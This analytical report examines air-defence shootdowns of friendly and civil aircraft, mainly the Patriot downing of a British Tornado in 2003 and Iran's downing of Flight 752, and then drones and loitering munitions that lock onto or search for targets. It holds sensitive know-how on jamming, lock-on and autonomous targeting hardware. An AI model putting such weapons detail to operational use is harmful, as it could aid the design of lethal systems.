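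### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and surface-to-air missiles. Anti-radiation missiles threaten it because they home in on radar signals and can destroy the radar a battery needs to defend itself. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. The aircraft, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

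According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began tracking the Tornado. A symbol on the display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and received no answer. The track now met all the criteria for classification as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew launched in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

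The crew launched the missile after the software misidentified a friendly jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to include the jet. The Cove, an Australian Army website, explains that the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world.

The IFF query should have caught the error, because it did not depend on the software's classification, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported a suspected power failure, which the crew could not detect because the equipment appeared to be working. An anti-radiation missile would not have replied either, so the lack of a reply was equally consistent with a missile and a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment.

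The battery had few other ways to check the classification. FlightGlobal also reported that it was operating autonomously because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, and that its operators were newly trained. A connected battery could have asked headquarters or a neighbouring unit whether British aircraft were returning to the base. The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, which might have been enough time for such a call.

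Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. He named the failed IFF, the broad criteria and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. The full list, in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003*, also includes firing doctrine, crew training, IFF procedures, autonomous operation, and the routing and control of aircraft. Commanders and planners had decided several of these before the crew saw the track. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the American troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", though they lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

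A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion, instantly killing its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to a headline in the AI Incident Database, which reposts The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), the system misclassified the aircraft and the missile was fired after approval. If so, the software again supplied the false identity and a person accepted it. However, a headline is much weaker evidence than the British inquiry, and it does not establish that the other problems in the Tornado case, such as the failed IFF and the missing communications equipment, contributed to White's death.

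### Later cases

| Case | What happened | Was automation a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines MH17, July 2014 | A surface-to-air missile destroyed an airliner over eastern Ukraine. All 298 people aboard died. | Not established |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, December 2024 | Russian air-defence fire damaged an airliner near Grozny, and it crashed in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 38 died. | Not established |
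| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter that was about to land on its carrier. | Failed equipment contributed, but so did rushed training |
| Three US F-15Es, March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces shot down three American aircraft over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. | No evidence of it. Press reports blame a fighter pilot |

Before blaming either the software or the people for the missile strikes on the two airliners, an investigator would need to know what the firing crew saw on its display, which mode the launcher was in and who gave the order. Evidence that a missile hit the aircraft does not establish these details.

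The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg also mistook a returning aircraft for a threat, in this case an F/A-18F flying back to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a navy command investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the incident. Failed equipment can leave a crew without the information it needs, which is a different fault from software choosing the wrong target.

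Three US F-15Es went down in Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, and the explanation for their loss changed within two days. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The term "air defences" covers fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground. Jennings's *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti 'friendly fire', crews eject* (2026) noted that neither Central Command nor Kuwait had identified the unit that fired.

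On 3 March, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single Kuwaiti pilot had launched three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The Greek news site Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* reported that Reuters could not independently verify that account.

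If the press accounts are right, a pilot chose to fire on three aircraft. The former fighter pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine found this "perplexing", because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft and the procedures call for a visual check. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data list all three as losses to friendly fire. The data confirm which side fired but do not explain why, and neither government appears to have published a final inquiry.

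### What the cases share

In every case with a detailed account, the people who fired were expecting an attack. The Vincennes crew had been warned of a possible attack over the holiday and was already in a gun battle, and the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The day before the Kuwaiti shootdown, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait.

The aircraft also often had ordinary reasons for flying towards the people who shot them down. The Tornado and both F/A-18s were returning to land, and the Vincennes lay beside the airliner's route. Air-defence units protect bases and carriers, so friendly aircraft have to approach them at the end of every mission. A system that ranks threats by distance and direction will place those aircraft near the top unless something identifies them as friendly.

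Automation was clearly a cause in only one of these cases, the loss of the Tornado, where the software classified the aircraft as a missile. It was probably also a cause of White's death, but the evidence for that is much weaker. On the Vincennes, the computers tracked the airliner correctly, and the errors came from how people used the IFF set, read their displays and passed on reports. Relying more on the computers might have saved Flight 655. The Patriot crew relied on its computer, and would have needed a reason to doubt it to avoid shooting down the Tornado.

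## The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Like the crews in the earlier shootdowns, the Iranian crew that fired on Flight 752 was expecting an attack. On 3 January 2020 a US drone strike near Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, a general in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The IRGC protects Iran's system of government and has air-defence units separate from the regular army's. On 8 January Iran retaliated and then waited for an American response.

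Most of what outsiders know about the shootdown comes from three documents. Iran's civil investigators published a factual report, *PS752 Accident Investigation* (Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2020), in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. In June 2021, Canada published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Global Affairs Canada, 2021), for which a team of public servants compared Iran's claims with public evidence and classified intelligence. Only Iran had full access to the witnesses and military records, and its investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit.

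### The night in Tehran time

The launcher, a Russian-made Tor-M1, reached Bidkaneh, west of Tehran, at about midnight, according to Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force. At about 02:00 Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American and allied troops. Iran later said the attack lasted about five minutes, while American sources said about two hours.

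Airliners kept landing and taking off at Tehran's Imam Khomeini International Airport. At 03:40 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred American carriers from the area because of "the potential for miscalculation or misidentification". At about 04:00 Iran's military took over approving departures, and airliners then needed clearance from the air-defence network before starting their engines.

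Iran says the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54, failed to align it properly with north, and left it on standby until 06:07. Four airliners took off during that time, at 05:00, 05:07, 05:17 and 05:39. At about 05:15 air traffic controllers stopped using four routes near the Iraqi border, but most of the country's airspace stayed open.

Flight 752, a Boeing 737-800 bound for Kyiv, was due to leave at 05:15 but was overweight, so the airline unloaded some baggage. The pilots asked for permission to start the engines at 05:51. Controllers passed the request to the military and received approval at 05:55. The aircraft took off at 06:12 with 167 passengers and nine crew, climbed normally and kept to its planned course.

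The table gives the times in Iran's final report, as reproduced by Global Affairs Canada. The July 2020 report put several events two or three seconds later and allowed for a three-second error.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The launcher's operator detects the aircraft |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre, according to Iran |
| 06:14:39 | He fires a missile |
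| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft, and the flight data recorder stops |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:15:15 | The cockpit voice recorder stops |
| 06:16:11 | A fire breaks out on the aircraft |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes at Khalajabad, southwest of Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard |

Hajizadeh said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide whether to shoot. According to Iran's own timeline, the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to call the centre. The pilots survived the first explosion. The voice recorder captured them trying to control the aircraft, which turned right, apparently back towards the airport, and stayed in the air for almost three and a half minutes.

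### Three days of denial

The pilot of an Iranian airliner approaching the airport saw the missiles and told the control tower. The controller seemed surprised and became increasingly frantic as he tried to contact Flight 752, which suggests that the tower had no warning of the attack. The pilot's report gave Iran's civil aviation authorities an eyewitness account almost immediately.

Iranian officials nevertheless denied that a missile had hit the aircraft. A transport ministry spokesman blamed an engine fire, and an armed forces spokesman called reports of a missile "psychological warfare". Before Iran changed its account, the investigative group Bellingcat and the New York Times matched videos of the explosion to a place on the aircraft's route. After three days of denial, Iran acknowledged responsibility "in the face of mounting evidence", according to the Associated Press' *Iran's final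 report on Ukraine jet crash blames human error* (2021). President Hassan Rouhani attributed the shootdown to "human error". Hajizadeh conceded that he had already known his forces had hit a target, but said he had not had permission to tell anyone.

### What the Tor-M1 does and what its operator decides

The Tor-M1, which NATO calls the SA-15, carries a search radar, a tracking radar and missiles on one vehicle. It can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometres away and up to 6 kilometres high. It needs a crew of three or four, including a commander, an operator and a driver.

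Much of the launcher's operation is automatic. Its search radar sweeps the sky, and its software marks any radar contact that meets set criteria as a target. A "target" here is any object worth following, whether friendly or hostile. The system measures the object's distance and direction, and also its altitude while tracking it. After a launch, the tracking radar follows the object while the launcher sends steering instructions to the missile. The warhead explodes near the object and sprays it with fragments.

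The operator decides what the object is and whether to fire at it. His main screen probably did little to help him identify the object, because such screens typically show an unidentified object only as an icon, whether it is a Boeing 737 or a cruise missile. Missile experts told Global Affairs Canada that he could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. He had 17 seconds to do so before the first one exploded.

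The operator made a separate decision to fire the second missile. Many air-defence forces fire two missiles in quick succession and then check the result, but this operator fired one, saw that the object was still flying, and fired again 30 seconds after the first launch.

The attack on Flight 752 was not autonomous, because a person in Tehran both classified the target and gave the order to launch. In the Patriot attack on the British Tornado, the software had classified the aircraft as a missile before the crew fired. Under the American definition, the Tor-M1 as its crew used it was at most a semi-autonomous weapon. The Geneva characterisation would also cover a launcher with an unused automatic mode, but neither Iran's factual report nor Canada's analysis describes such a mode, so on this evidence the Tor-M1 does not qualify as an autonomous weapon.

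### How the misalignment moved the aircraft

Compass directions are measured in degrees clockwise from north, so east is 90°, south is 180° and west is 270°. The azimuth is the direction from the launcher to the aircraft, and the course is the direction in which the aircraft is flying.

When the operator detected Flight 752, it was at an azimuth of 143°, to the southeast, and was flying northwest on a course of 309°. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization found that the misalignment added 107° to every direction on the operator's display:

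azimuth: 143° + 107° = 250°

course: 309° + 107° = 416°, which is the same as 56° (416° − 360°)

An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be flying northeast towards Tehran from the direction of Iraq. The final report lowered the estimate of the misalignment to 105°, which changes the apparent direction by only two degrees.

| | True value | Turned by 107° | Turned by 105° | Display reading given by Iran in July 2020 |
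|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth | 143° | 250° | 248° | 250° |
| Course | 309° | 56° | 54° | 52° |

Iran's figure of 52° is the target's course, not its bearing from the launcher. The factual report describes a target at a "250-degree azimuth, flying on a 52-degree course". It does not explain why the course was 52° rather than 56°. A true course of 305° would give 52°, so the two figures may come from slightly different moments or from different instruments. The gap is too small to affect the explanation, since both courses point northeast.

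With a correctly aligned display, the operator would still have seen an object coming towards him, but it would have come from the airport. The launcher was at a bearing of 323° from the aircraft (143° + 180°), and Flight 752 was flying within 14° of that bearing. The misalignment rotated every direction by the same amount, so it did not change this angle.

The error also should not have affected the aircraft's speed or climb on the display, according to experts consulted by Global Affairs Canada. An airliner climbs steadily two minutes after take-off, while a cruise missile normally flies low and level. But Canada could not find out how precisely this launcher showed altitude, so nobody outside Iran knows how clearly the operator could see the climb.

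The same error would have made the launcher worse at defending against missiles, because one arriving from 250° would have appeared at 357°, almost due north. If the operator had orders to watch the sector facing Iraq, he was in fact watching the sky near the airport. The Canadian team's experts thought he might then have fixed his attention on anything in that sector and overlooked signs that the target was an airliner.

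### The safeguards at the launcher

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization described a chain of four failures: the launcher was misaligned, its operator misidentified the aircraft, contact with the coordination centre failed, and the operator fired without permission. It said that preventing any one of these failures would have saved the aircraft.

Missile experts told Global Affairs Canada that an operator could conceivably introduce an alignment error of 105°, but the Canadian team doubted Iran's account of how it happened. A Tor-M1 can lose its orientation and need realignment if the crew switches it off and carries it on a trailer. The launcher would probably have driven itself the 100 metres in Iran's account, and such systems do not usually need realignment after a short drive. The crew might therefore have made the mistake when it set up the launcher around midnight, but Canada found no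 information to confirm this.

Flight 752 was identifying itself correctly. Air traffic control was receiving its transponder replies and its ADS-B signal, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. It is unknown whether the launcher could receive either. Russian IFF equipment is known to use a different radio band from civil transponders, so even a working IFF set on the launcher might have received no answer from an airliner. Some armed forces with older launchers mark civil air routes on the display by hand, but Iran has not said whether this crew did. The Tor-M1 is also known to carry a camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although the glow near the horizon could have made them hard to see in the dark.

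Nineteen minutes before the launcher's operator saw Flight 752, Iran's military had cleared it to start its engines. Iran said it had introduced these clearances so that its air defences would not mistake airliners for enemies. The clearances could prevent this only if someone told the launcher's crew which aircraft was about to take off, and Iran has published nothing to show whether anyone did.

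Iran says that the operator reported the object but that the message never reached the coordination centre, whose recordings do not contain it. Global Affairs Canada could not confirm that he made the call. Hajizadeh suggested that enemy jamming or a clogged network might have blocked it. Tehran's military prosecutor said no solid evidence supported theories of a cyberattack or network disruption, and Canada found no evidence of jamming. The Canadian team thought it more likely that the radio network or the people answering it were overloaded. But an overloaded network should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not said that it did.

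An operator who could not reach the centre had no authority to fire. Canada considered it very unlikely that anyone had given the operator that authority, although commanders had probably delegated some decisions to lower levels because of the alert. If Iran's account is right, the launcher could fire without a code or signal from the centre, so the rule against firing worked only if the operator obeyed it.

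These four safeguards were much less independent than they appear. The same operator had to identify the aircraft and hold fire when the centre did not answer, and by then he believed that a cruise missile was approaching. Hajizadeh said that the air-defence network had warned its units several times that night of incoming cruise missiles, which would have made a mistaken alarm seem more credible. A reply from the centre could have given the operator information from outside the launcher.

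### The decision to leave the airspace open

Iran could have prevented the shootdown by grounding airliners. Its military says that, before attacking the bases in Iraq, it rated the risk of misidentification "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border, "high" on the four nearby routes, and "low" for departures from Tehran's main airport.

Iran argued that aircraft near the border would have too little time to get away if the United States struck back. Global Affairs Canada found this argument unconvincing. Nobody in Iran could know when or where an American strike would come, and the IRGC had placed launchers beneath the flight paths at the airport, which suggests that its commanders regarded the area as a possible target. Controllers also took about three hours after the missile launch to clear the supposedly more dangerous border routes.

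A more basic flaw in the assessment was that the original estimate left out mistakes by launcher crews, as Iran's military acknowledged. An estimate of the risk of misidentification has little value if it excludes the people who might misidentify an aircraft. The military later repeated the calculation with the errors that led to the shootdown, again concluded that Flight 752 had been safe to fly, and said that no further precautions would have been necessary. If the risk still comes out "low" with those errors included, Iran should publish its reasoning, because the result is hard to believe.

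There are several theories about why Iran kept its airspace open. One is that closing it would have warned the United States of the missile attack. Hassan Rezaeifar, who then led Iran's investigation, said something similar in a recorded call with a victim's relative. But Iran had told Iraqi officials about the attack hours in advance and expected them to inform the Americans, and secrecy could not justify leaving the airspace open once the missiles had landed. Other theories are that Iran feared capital would leave the country or wanted airliners in the sky to deter an American strike. Canada could not establish whether economic considerations played a part and found no information confirming that Iran used airliners as a shield.

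Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called keeping the airspace open "a technical decision as well as a political decision". Hajizadeh said that his units had asked for it to be closed, but Canada found no evidence of this. If they did ask, military officers recognised the danger and someone overruled them, which would contradict the claim that the risk was low.

International rules do not specify exactly when a country must close its airspace, but they are clearer about warnings. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, treats airspace as a conflict zone when forces there are on heightened alert, even if no fighting has begun, and recommends that governments tell airlines about the threat. Iran has often issued notices to airlines for military exercises. That night it issued none before the shootdown, and the two it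 published afterward, at 09:19 and 10:23, only announced changes to air routes.

Iran's final report put some of the responsibility on Ukraine International Airlines, saying it should have followed events on social media. Iranian news agencies began reporting the missile launch at 02:27, and the FAA used Twitter to announce its flight ban at 05:22, 50 minutes before Flight 752 took off. However, the airline was not on the FAA's distribution list, and the report acknowledged that no other airline leaving the airport had restricted its flights. Even a well-informed airline could not have known that there were missile launchers beside the departure route, because only the Iranian military had that information.

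### One operator's errors or a failure of command

Iran and Canada agree that an IRGC operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target, but they disagree about how much of the shootdown this explains. According to Aviation Safety Network, Iran's final report lists the launch of two missiles as the cause and "an unanticipated error in threat identifications" as a contributing factor. On this view, the precautions were sound and failed because of one man's error.

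Canada replies that a properly working command would have caught the operator's errors. Its main evidence is that nine airliners left the airport on similar paths that night before Flight 752. A misaligned display would have shown them all coming from a place with no airport. If the operator followed his orders, he would have asked the coordination centre about them. The centre should have known where those aircraft were and noticed that his directions were wrong by more than 90 degrees.

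The strength of this argument depends on when the misalignment began and whether the radar was on. Missile experts told Global Affairs Canada that a launcher on standby typically has its radar switched off.

| Misaligned from | Radar | Earlier departures that could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| About midnight | On all night | 9 |
| 04:54 | On | 4 |
| 04:54 | Off until 06:07 | 0 |

Iran's version corresponds to the last row. Five airliners had left by 04:54, the other four left while the launcher was on standby, and Flight 752 was the first departure the operator could have seen on the faulty display. If this is true, the earlier flights are not evidence against the coordination centre.

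Canada did not believe the claim about standby. Iran was at its highest level of alert, and Hajizadeh had described the crews' fingers as "hovering over buttons to fire", so it would have been strange to leave a launcher inactive for 73 minutes. That is a good reason to doubt the claim, but it does not prove what this crew did. The Canadian team went further and concluded from "the totality of available information" that Iran had tracked several aircraft and could not tell airliners from threats. Some of that information is classified, so outsiders cannot check how strongly it supports the conclusion.

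Canada's version also doesn't explain why the operator, if he had been watching airliners on a misaligned display for hours, fired at Flight 752 and not at the others. His earlier calls may have gone through, and the centre may have told him each time that the aircraft was harmless, without noticing that the direction he reported was wrong. The call about Flight 752 may then have failed. Neither government has published evidence for this sequence, but it would fit both Iran's claim of a communications failure and Canada's criticism of the command.

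Canada's account deserves more trust than Iran's. Canada was seeking reparations from Iran and had a reason to blame the whole state, but its team found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shootdown, which did not help its government's case. Iran had better access to the facts but used it selectively. Its investigation board is part of the civil aviation authority, which is under a government ministry, and the board's final report examined the operator's mistakes but not his training, his supervision or the rest of his crew.

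A Tor-M1 normally has a commander as well as an operator, and Iran's failure to say what the commander did during those 43 seconds is a serious omission. Canada also obtained unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the system. If so, inexperience is unlikely to explain his errors, and the IRGC would need to review what he taught others.

Even if Iran's account of the standby is correct, Canada's criticism is still valid on other points. Commanders, not the operator, chose to put a launcher on high alert beside a busy airport, give it a communications link that apparently failed and had no working backup, and rely on clearances that may never have reached the crew.

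### The doubts of Ukraine and the families

Ukraine dismissed Iran's final report as "a cynical attempt to hide (the) true causes" of the disaster, according to AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021). Ukraine's foreign minister also called the report "selective" and "deceitful". AFP noted that the report gave two paragraphs to the causes, and IranWire, a news site that covers Iran, said it was 285 pages long.

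IranWire thought that the final report raised points Iran had not mentioned before, which is more accurate than the Associated Press's finding that it contained no new details about the shootdown. The factual report of July 2020 had said that the crew moved the launcher, but it did not give the distance or time, or mention standby. These additions are important because they would excuse the coordination centre for missing the error, but they appeared 14 months after the event and without supporting records.

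The victims' families have carried out their own investigation, and their association, PS752 Justice (2023), accuses Iran of obfuscation. Its report covers Iran's failure to secure the crash site, the delay in analysing the flight recorders and breaches of international regulations by Iranian investigators. Strong evidence supports the complaint about the site. Photographs show bulldozers among the wreckage within hours of the crash, and foreign journalists who arrived two days later found that most of the pieces were gone. Foreign investigators therefore could not examine the wreckage where it fell, which may be one reason nobody has established how much damage the second missile did. However, the wreckage could not have shown what the operator saw on his display, so its removal is better evidence about Iran's honesty than about the cause of the launch.

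Some people suspect that Iran shot the aircraft down deliberately. Global Affairs Canada examined several of the reasons for this suspicion and found innocent explanations:

- There were claims that passengers had been taken off the aircraft beforehand. Two people with bookings did not board, one because he or she never came to the airport and the other for personal reasons, and the team found no sign that anyone had been removed.
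- A relative noticed that a tracking website showed an earlier airliner making sharp turns, as if to avoid military sites. An airliner cannot make such turns, so the picture was almost certainly a data error.
- In a recording obtained by CBC News, a man identified as Zarif says that there are "a thousand possibilities", including an attack by infiltrators. The team took this as speculation about what he might never learn.

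These findings remove some grounds for suspicion, but they cannot prove what the operator believed. The evidence for a mistake is mostly indirect. The misalignment would explain why the airliner looked like an incoming missile, the network had reportedly warned of such missiles, and no sign of an order has emerged. Misidentification is the most likely explanation, though it rests partly on a misalignment that only Iran reported. The launcher's specifications are consistent with that misalignment.

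### What only Iran can settle

Iran's military prosecutor announced indictments against ten people but did not name them or publish the evidence. Iran also said in July 2020 that unspecified military measures had made a similar event improbable. Neither statement gives enough detail for anyone outside Iran to check it.

The records that could do so are the launcher's own data, the coordination centre's recordings and the IRGC's orders for the night. They bear on five questions:

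- when the misalignment arose, and whether the radar was really off until 06:07
- what the display showed of the aircraft's altitude and climb, and whether the launcher had a working means of recognising civil aircraft
- whether the centre had been told about Flight 752, and whether it passed that information to any launcher
- whether the operator called the centre at 06:14:19, and whether other launchers lost contact at the same time
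- who decided to keep the airspace open, and whether the IRGC had asked for it to be closed

Canada asked for evidence on most of these points in 2021. The launcher's data would be the most useful record. If they show the radar was tracking the Qatar Airways flight that left at 05:39, Iran's account of the standby is false, and the people supervising the operator had at least half an hour to find the error.

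## Drones and loitering munitions that complete an attack on their own

The operator who fired on Flight 752 could probably have stopped his first missile within 17 seconds of launch. The crew of an attack drone can't stop it once the radio link fails, and some drones have no link. In either case, the drone completes the attack by itself, but whether it also chose the target depends on its software.

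### Three degrees of autonomy

The simplest of these drones flies itself to coordinates that a person chose and hits them regardless of what is there. It usually follows satellite navigation signals, but it can use a camera where jamming makes those signals unreliable. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images.

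A more advanced drone can lock onto a target. The operator marks the target in the drone's video, and the software finds it again in each new picture and steers towards it. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Russia mass-produces one such drone, the Molniya, from foam and plywood. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background but does not work out what kind of object it is. This means that only the operator identifies the target. The software can also switch to the wrong object, for example when a van passes in front of a marked truck, much as radar software can confuse two tracks.

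The most autonomous of the three kinds of drone searches for a target. People give it an area and a class of object, such as trucks, and it attacks something that matches. Only this kind is an autonomous weapon, because no person chooses the specific target.

| | What a person chooses | What the software chooses | Last point at which a person must judge the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic navigation | A place | The route | Before launch |
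| Lock | A particular object | The path to it | When marking the object |
| Search | An area and a class of object | The particular object | Never |

### Why jamming encourages autonomy

Most attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link so that a pilot can see and steer. Both armies jam these links so heavily that many drones fail before reaching their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

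A lock solves this problem if the pilot has time to recognise the target and lock on before jamming cuts the link. Suppose a pilot can recognise a truck from 600 metres and a jammer on the truck cuts the link at 400 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second gives the pilot 8 seconds to lock on, and the software then steers it to the truck. If a stronger jammer cuts the link at 1,000 metres, the pilot never gets a clear view of the truck. The army then needs either a different kind of link or a drone that can find the truck itself.

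Russia initially responded to jamming by changing the control link, and was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. The cable keeps a person in control, but it adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance. Drones without any link also avoid revealing their operator's position, which matters because pilots have become prime targets in this war. Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to let software choose targets, but it makes the alternatives less practical.

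### Drones that lock on to a person's choice

Both armies now use locks routinely. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that lost contact with its operator in November 2025 but still struck the target the operator had selected, probably a Russian tank. The military newsletter Trench Art reports that the technology spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and among medium-range ones in 2026.

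Nobody has published a reliable count of these drones. Breaking Defense (2025) put AI-guided drones at about 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases, and an analyst estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance. In September 2026 Salon still described drones with AI functions as a small percentage of the millions the two sides had deployed. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting figure, so the increase could be from dozens or from thousands.

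Most performance claims come from people who make or use the drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times. Another CSIS study, based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, found that hit rates rose from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The improvement is plausible because a lock works during the seconds when jamming is worst, but hit rates don't measure whether the pilot marked the right object.

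Some manufacturers' claims look doubtful. The Russian company ZALA Aero says its Lancet loitering munition has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which would suggest advanced automatic guidance. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like manual steering.

### Drones that may have chosen their own targets

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones in Ukraine still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Since then, evidence of drones that search for targets has come from both sides.

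The Russian V2U is the best-documented model. Ukrainian specialists found that captured V2Us carried a small Nvidia computer and a neural network trained to detect objects in pictures. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 also had mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used to steer them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could steer them. The computer and software suggest that these later drones did more than fly to coordinates. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

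CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together. If the software selected that target, this may be the closest recorded case to a misidentified strike by a searching drone. However, V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. CSIS does not say how the drones' software classified the vehicles or people.

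CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that can take a goal, plan its own route, find the target and decide how to strike it. An autonomous weapon needs to do much less than that, so this does not contradict the think tank's finding about the V2U.

The other main case is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that operators had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before it reached the station and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

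Investigators found that the drones used in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. A drone that navigates by itself but does not choose targets could have the same equipment. The code on an unencrypted Nvidia computer is stronger evidence, because Ukrainian officials say it showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed the model of computer from photographs, but only the Ukrainian side has described the code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the photographs show two other drones, which had failed to explode.

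The published accounts do not settle whether the drone selected its target. Salon calls the attack "a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting", since people had chosen the petrol station. If the software could only decide which part of the station to hit, the crew selected the target and the drone selected an aim point. If it would have attacked any propane tank it saw on the way, the drone selected the target.

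The deaths also do not appear to result from misidentification, as nothing suggests that the software mistook the wall for a tank. People had decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone failed to reach its destination.

Ukraine may have used a searching drone earlier. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a test in which ten quadcopters reportedly flew to a section of the front near Chasiv Yar without a communications link and attacked what they found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024. "Everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead", Kokhanovskyy said, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". But Ukraine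 has not confirmed the test, and Kokhanovskyy was not there and said the method never went into wider use.

Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, but officials have discussed relaxing the rule with defence companies. Small Wars Journal describes a broader ban on any AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's reports of AI-guided strikes. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

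There is much less public evidence from outside Ukraine. Both sides in Sudan's civil war have used attack drones, including loitering munitions, but there appears to be no public evidence that any of them picked its own target. In the Middle East, the best-known reports concern software that proposes targets to people. The Iranian Shahed-136, from which Russia developed its Geran drones, normally flies to coordinates set before launch. Salon reports that some Gerans now carry a seeker, and adding that one part can turn a drone that flies to preset coordinates into one that homes in on a target.

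### The Kargu-2 and the radar-seeking munition

Many articles name the Turkish Kargu-2 as the first autonomous weapon to attack people. The claim comes from a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the weapons could attack without a data link and had a "fire, forget and find" capability.

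The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do but did not identify an attack in which the drone had chosen its target, or anyone it had killed that way. It also wrote that the fighters were "remotely engaged", which could mean operators were in control. The manufacturer, STM, later said the drone attacks only after an operator gives the command.

Under the Geneva characterisation, the Kargu-2 would be an autonomous weapon if its software could search for targets, even if every crew in Libya flew it by hand. The panel's report is therefore better evidence that the drone is an autonomous weapon than that it was the first to kill people autonomously.

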